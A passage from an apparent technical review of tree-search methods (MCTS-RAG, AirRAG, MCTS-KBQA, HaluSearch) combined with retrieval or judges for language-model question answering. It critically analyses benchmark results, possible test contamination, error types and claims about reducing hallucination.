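On GPQA, retrieval alone raised Qwen's score by about 6 points and tree search alone lowered it by about 3, but together they raised it by about 30. The effect on FoolMeTwice was similar but smaller. On ComplexWebQuestions, tree search alone gave Qwen 21 of the 27 points it gained. Qwen had probably memorised many of the facts in those questions and mainly needed help combining them.

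Comparing MCTS-RAG with a single search overstates the tree's benefit, because MCTS-RAG can also search several times. Search-o1, which fetches documents as it reasons but follows only one path, scored 54.5% on GPQA with Qwen and 58.8% with Llama. The tree's advantage over Search-o1 is about 10 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama.

Raising the number of simulations from four to sixteen increased Qwen's scores further, to 84.3% on GPQA, 71.2% on ComplexWebQuestions and 74.1% on FoolMeTwice. But each extra simulation can also send more queries to the search engine, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the tree either. The experiments also don't compare the tree search with a vote among separate paths.

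### Reasons to doubt the size of the gain

The scores for the full system are inconsistent. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues compared the Qwen version with and without its two retrieval actions. This time the full system scored 53.2% on GPQA instead of 64.6%, which would put it slightly below Search-o1. On ComplexWebQuestions it scored 56.7%, only about one point more than without retrieval. But retrieval added 21 points on GPQA, so the results still support the finding that the two methods work better together on science questions.

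The test sets also seem small, since most of the scores match a whole number of right answers out of about 100 questions (for example, 35 out of 101 is 34.65%). With so few questions, chance can move a score by up to about ten points in either direction. This could explain the gap between the two GPQA scores for the full system, but not the whole difference between 32% and 65%.

The web search may also have found the test answers. GPQA's questions are meant to be "Google-proof" (the GP in the name), meaning that a web search should not be enough to answer them. But they have been public since 2023, and for GPQA the system searched Wikipedia and the web through Bing. Llama scored lower than Qwen on GPQA in the other three conditions but about ten points higher with MCTS-RAG, which could happen if the retrieved pages contained the answers.

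One of the published examples looks like such a case. The question is how many products, not counting ethene, can form when a catalyst acts on racemic 3-methylpent-1-ene, an equal mixture of the molecule's left-handed and right-handed forms. With a single search, the model found a general description of the reaction and answered three. MCTS-RAG found a passage that gives the total "excluding ethene" at the end as six, which is the reference answer. The passage was probably written about this question, since it has the same unusual condition.

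The passage's explanation is also wrong. It attributes four products to pairs of molecules joining and two to single molecules closing into a ring, but ring closing needs two double bonds and this molecule has only one. All six products come from joining. A pair can be two left-handed molecules, two right-handed ones or one of each, and each pair can take two shapes around its new double bond. The accuracy score counts the response as correct despite this false explanation, so the score can't support the paper's claim that MCTS-RAG reduces hallucination.

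### A larger test with a fixed library

Feng and colleagues ran a similar system, AirRAG, on 1,000 questions from each benchmark. It searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which is much less likely than the live web to contain discussions of test questions. Its five actions are to analyse the question, answer from memory, retrieve and answer, rewrite a query, and summarise. These are the accuracy scores with Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of questions that need several facts:

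| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 34.8% | 7.5% | 44.1% |
| One search | 56.9% | 8.3% | 42.8% |
| Search-o1 | 54.2% | 18.5% | 53.6% |
| ReSearch, a model trained to search | 68.1% | 27.4% | 61.0% |
| AirRAG | 70.0% | 23.6% | 63.2% |

The bridge question comes from MuSiQue, where a single search added less than one point. Across the three sets, AirRAG averaged about 16 points more than a single search.

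Little of that gain can come from tree search, because AirRAG ran only one simulation and generated only one version of each step. With these settings, every finished path gets a reward of 1, so the rewards can't be used to tell good paths from bad ones. The gain must come mostly from splitting questions and rewriting queries. ReSearch, which was trained to search through reinforcement learning and uses no tree, did about as well.

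Wider exploration brought smaller gains. In a separate comparison, writing three versions of each step instead of one raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 62.1%, and making the planning and query steps more varied raised it to 63.9%. Among the methods for choosing a final answer, a trained judge did best, while picking the answer most similar to the others was only slightly better than the average candidate. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a larger search space adds noise.

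AirRAG also helps larger models. Qwen3-235B, with reasoning on, averaged 57.8% over five benchmarks with a single search and 70.7% with AirRAG. On HotpotQA, AirRAG took 12.8 seconds per question, compared with 3.8 for a single search.

These scores are somewhat lenient because an answer counts as accurate if it contains the reference answer anywhere. A model that named both the Delaware River and a wrong river would get full marks.

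### How a search amplifies an early mistake

AirRAG could have named the wrong river, because New York also has a Crum Creek, which flows into the Mohawk River. It found both creeks and chose the right one. If an early search had returned only the creek in New York, every path that continued from there would have looked up that creek's mouth and answered "Mohawk River". Each later step would have been accurate and supported by a document.

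Hu and colleagues call this an amplification error and list it first among three error types in MCTS-RAG. The search can make the mistake worse. If consistent answers earn high rewards, UCT runs more simulations down the same branch, and the vote then counts the resulting paths as if they were separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose a search finds the right creek 80% of the time and the model makes no other mistakes. If five paths each run their own search, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right 94% of the time. If all five branch off after one shared search, they are all right or all wrong, so the vote is right only 80% of the time. Running more simulations below the shared search doesn't help. To correct a wrong result, the program has to go back and search again, but when its paths agree, there is little to indicate that it should.

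In the second type of error, factual confusion, the model misinterprets what it has retrieved. In one example, the model was asked which US president was in office at the first Moon landing. It retrieved information about John F. Kennedy's 1962 speech on going to the Moon and Richard Nixon's phone call to Neil Armstrong during the landing. It answered Kennedy, reasoning that he had set the goal. This is an intrinsic hallucination because the answer contradicted the evidence for Nixon in the prompt.

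The third type is information overload. The model had to name the capital of the country with the longest coastline, and correctly found that the country was Canada. But the retrieved documents contained many figures about coastlines, and the model answered with one of them, "202,080 km", instead of "Ottawa".

### Searching a knowledge graph

MCTS-RAG and AirRAG retrieve text, so their results don't show how well combining retrieval with tree search works on structured data. In *MCTS-KBQA*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) applied tree search to two large knowledge graphs, Freebase and Wikidata. At each step, the model can look up a person or thing, list the types of link around it, run a query in SPARQL (a query language for graphs), or finish. To find the form of government of the country whose anthem is "Le Mali", the model could look up the anthem, find its link to a country, and then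 look for a link from that country to its form of government.

Their faster version scores every step without continuing to an answer:

reward = α · σ( β · log( PPL(H) / PPL(H, Q) ) )

H is the record of actions so far with the latest result, and Q is the question. PPL is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. σ again gives a number between 0 and 1, and α and β set the scale. If H contains information related to the question, adding Q makes the text easier to predict on average and raises the reward. With α and β both at 1, the reward is 0.55 if adding Q lowers the perplexity from 12 to 10, and 0.44 if it raises the perplexity from 12 to 15. The program first removes the model's thoughts and any search terms that may copy the question, because these would make the question easy to predict.

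This reward measures relevance, not truth, much like the word-overlap formula that Kwok and colleagues used for tables. At the end, the program takes a majority vote among the queries' results.

The experiments include the comparisons that the MCTS-RAG results lack. All the rows below use a small open model that received extra training on 100 to 450 worked examples per benchmark. Scores are F1, except for KQA Pro, which uses accuracy:

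| Method | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP | GrailQA | KQA Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One path | 37.5% | 56.8% | 55.7% | 75.8% |
| Vote over five separate paths | 56.0% | 65.8% | 64.9% | 83.4% |
| Tree search that picks branches at random | 55.5% | 67.0% | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| Fast tree search, same reward for every step | 58.0% | 66.2% | 70.8% | 75.6% |
| Fast tree search with the reward above | 70.2% | 73.9% | 80.5% | 86.4% |

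On ComplexWebQuestions, voting accounted for 18.5 of the 32.7 points gained over a single path, and tree search with informative rewards added the other 14.2. When every step got the same reward, tree search beat voting by only two points. On KQA Pro, the full method beat voting by only three points. How much tree search adds to voting therefore depends on the questions and on the judge.

KBQA-o1, an earlier tree search that trains its own reward model, scored 78.5% on GrailQA, close to the 80.5% here. The comparison is rough because the two systems had different training data.

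An incomplete graph would cause a problem that these benchmarks don't measure, because their questions have known answers. Only queries that return a result count in the vote. This is sensible when the graph is complete, since an empty result then usually means that the query is faulty. But if the graph has no entry for Mali's form of government, the correct query returns nothing and is excluded, while a query that follows another link, perhaps to a former government, returns a result and can win. The search continues until it has enough non-empty results or reaches a limit, so it can replace a correct "no record" with a false answer. Shi and colleagues found the same weakness in spreadsheet agents, which tended to go ahead with any calculation that ran.

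### Choosing among things the model already knows

Without a graph or documents, a tree search can draw only on the model's memory. *Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a search of this kind, called HaluSearch. Each branch adds one sentence to an answer. The model writes ten possible next sentences and completes the answer five times from each, and a judge rates the completed answers for hallucination. The search repeats this up to twenty times.

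One question was whether people in medieval times could easily catch unicorns. Some of the model's sentences treated unicorns as real animals, and others described them as mythical. The judge preferred the second kind, and the final answer was that unicorns don't exist. The model had the right information from the start but didn't use it consistently.

These are some of the accuracy scores on SimpleQA and on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite false answers, like the one about unicorns.

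| Method | Llama 3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1-8B, SimpleQA | Qwen2-7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2-7B, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24.5% | 3.0% | 26.5% | 5.5% |
| Best of 20 answers | 43.5% | 5.5% | 37.5% | 6.0% |
| Tree search, GPT-4 as judge | 47.5% | 8.5% | 45.1% | 12.5% |
| Tree search, same small model trained as judge | 45.5% | 7.5% | 40.0% | 6.5% |

On TruthfulQA, choosing the best of 20 complete answers produced most of the gain for Llama and more than half of it for Qwen. The tree search also had the advantage of more computation, since its settings allow up to 1,000 completed answers per question.

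Both models still failed on at least 87% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA. Qwen's best score also depended on GPT-4, a much larger model that may have learned some of the answers in training. With a trained copy of Qwen as the judge, the score was only one point higher than with direct answering. With a version of this judge that wrote a critique before scoring, Qwen reached 8.5%. Cheng and colleagues also found that gains from more search level off, which they attribute to the limits of the model's knowledge and the judge's accuracy.

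Other claims that tree search reduces hallucination have less support. *Prompt-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Models* (Duan and Wang, 2025) compares GLM-4-flash using tree search with GPT-3.5-Turbo using other methods, so a difference in scores could come from either the model or the method. The paper reports only scores on science questions, not hallucination rates. In its table, GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 62.3% with an existing form of tree search and 62.2% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

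Search helps more when a model sometimes produces the right answer than when it never learned the fact. If a model answers correctly 5% of the time, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of including the right answer at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a good judge can then pick it out. If the model never learned someone's birthday and guesses among 365 dates, 1,000 attempts will probably include the right one, but a judge that never learned the date either has no basis for choosing it. A judge that did learn the date can select it, but the same judge could have answered the question without a search.
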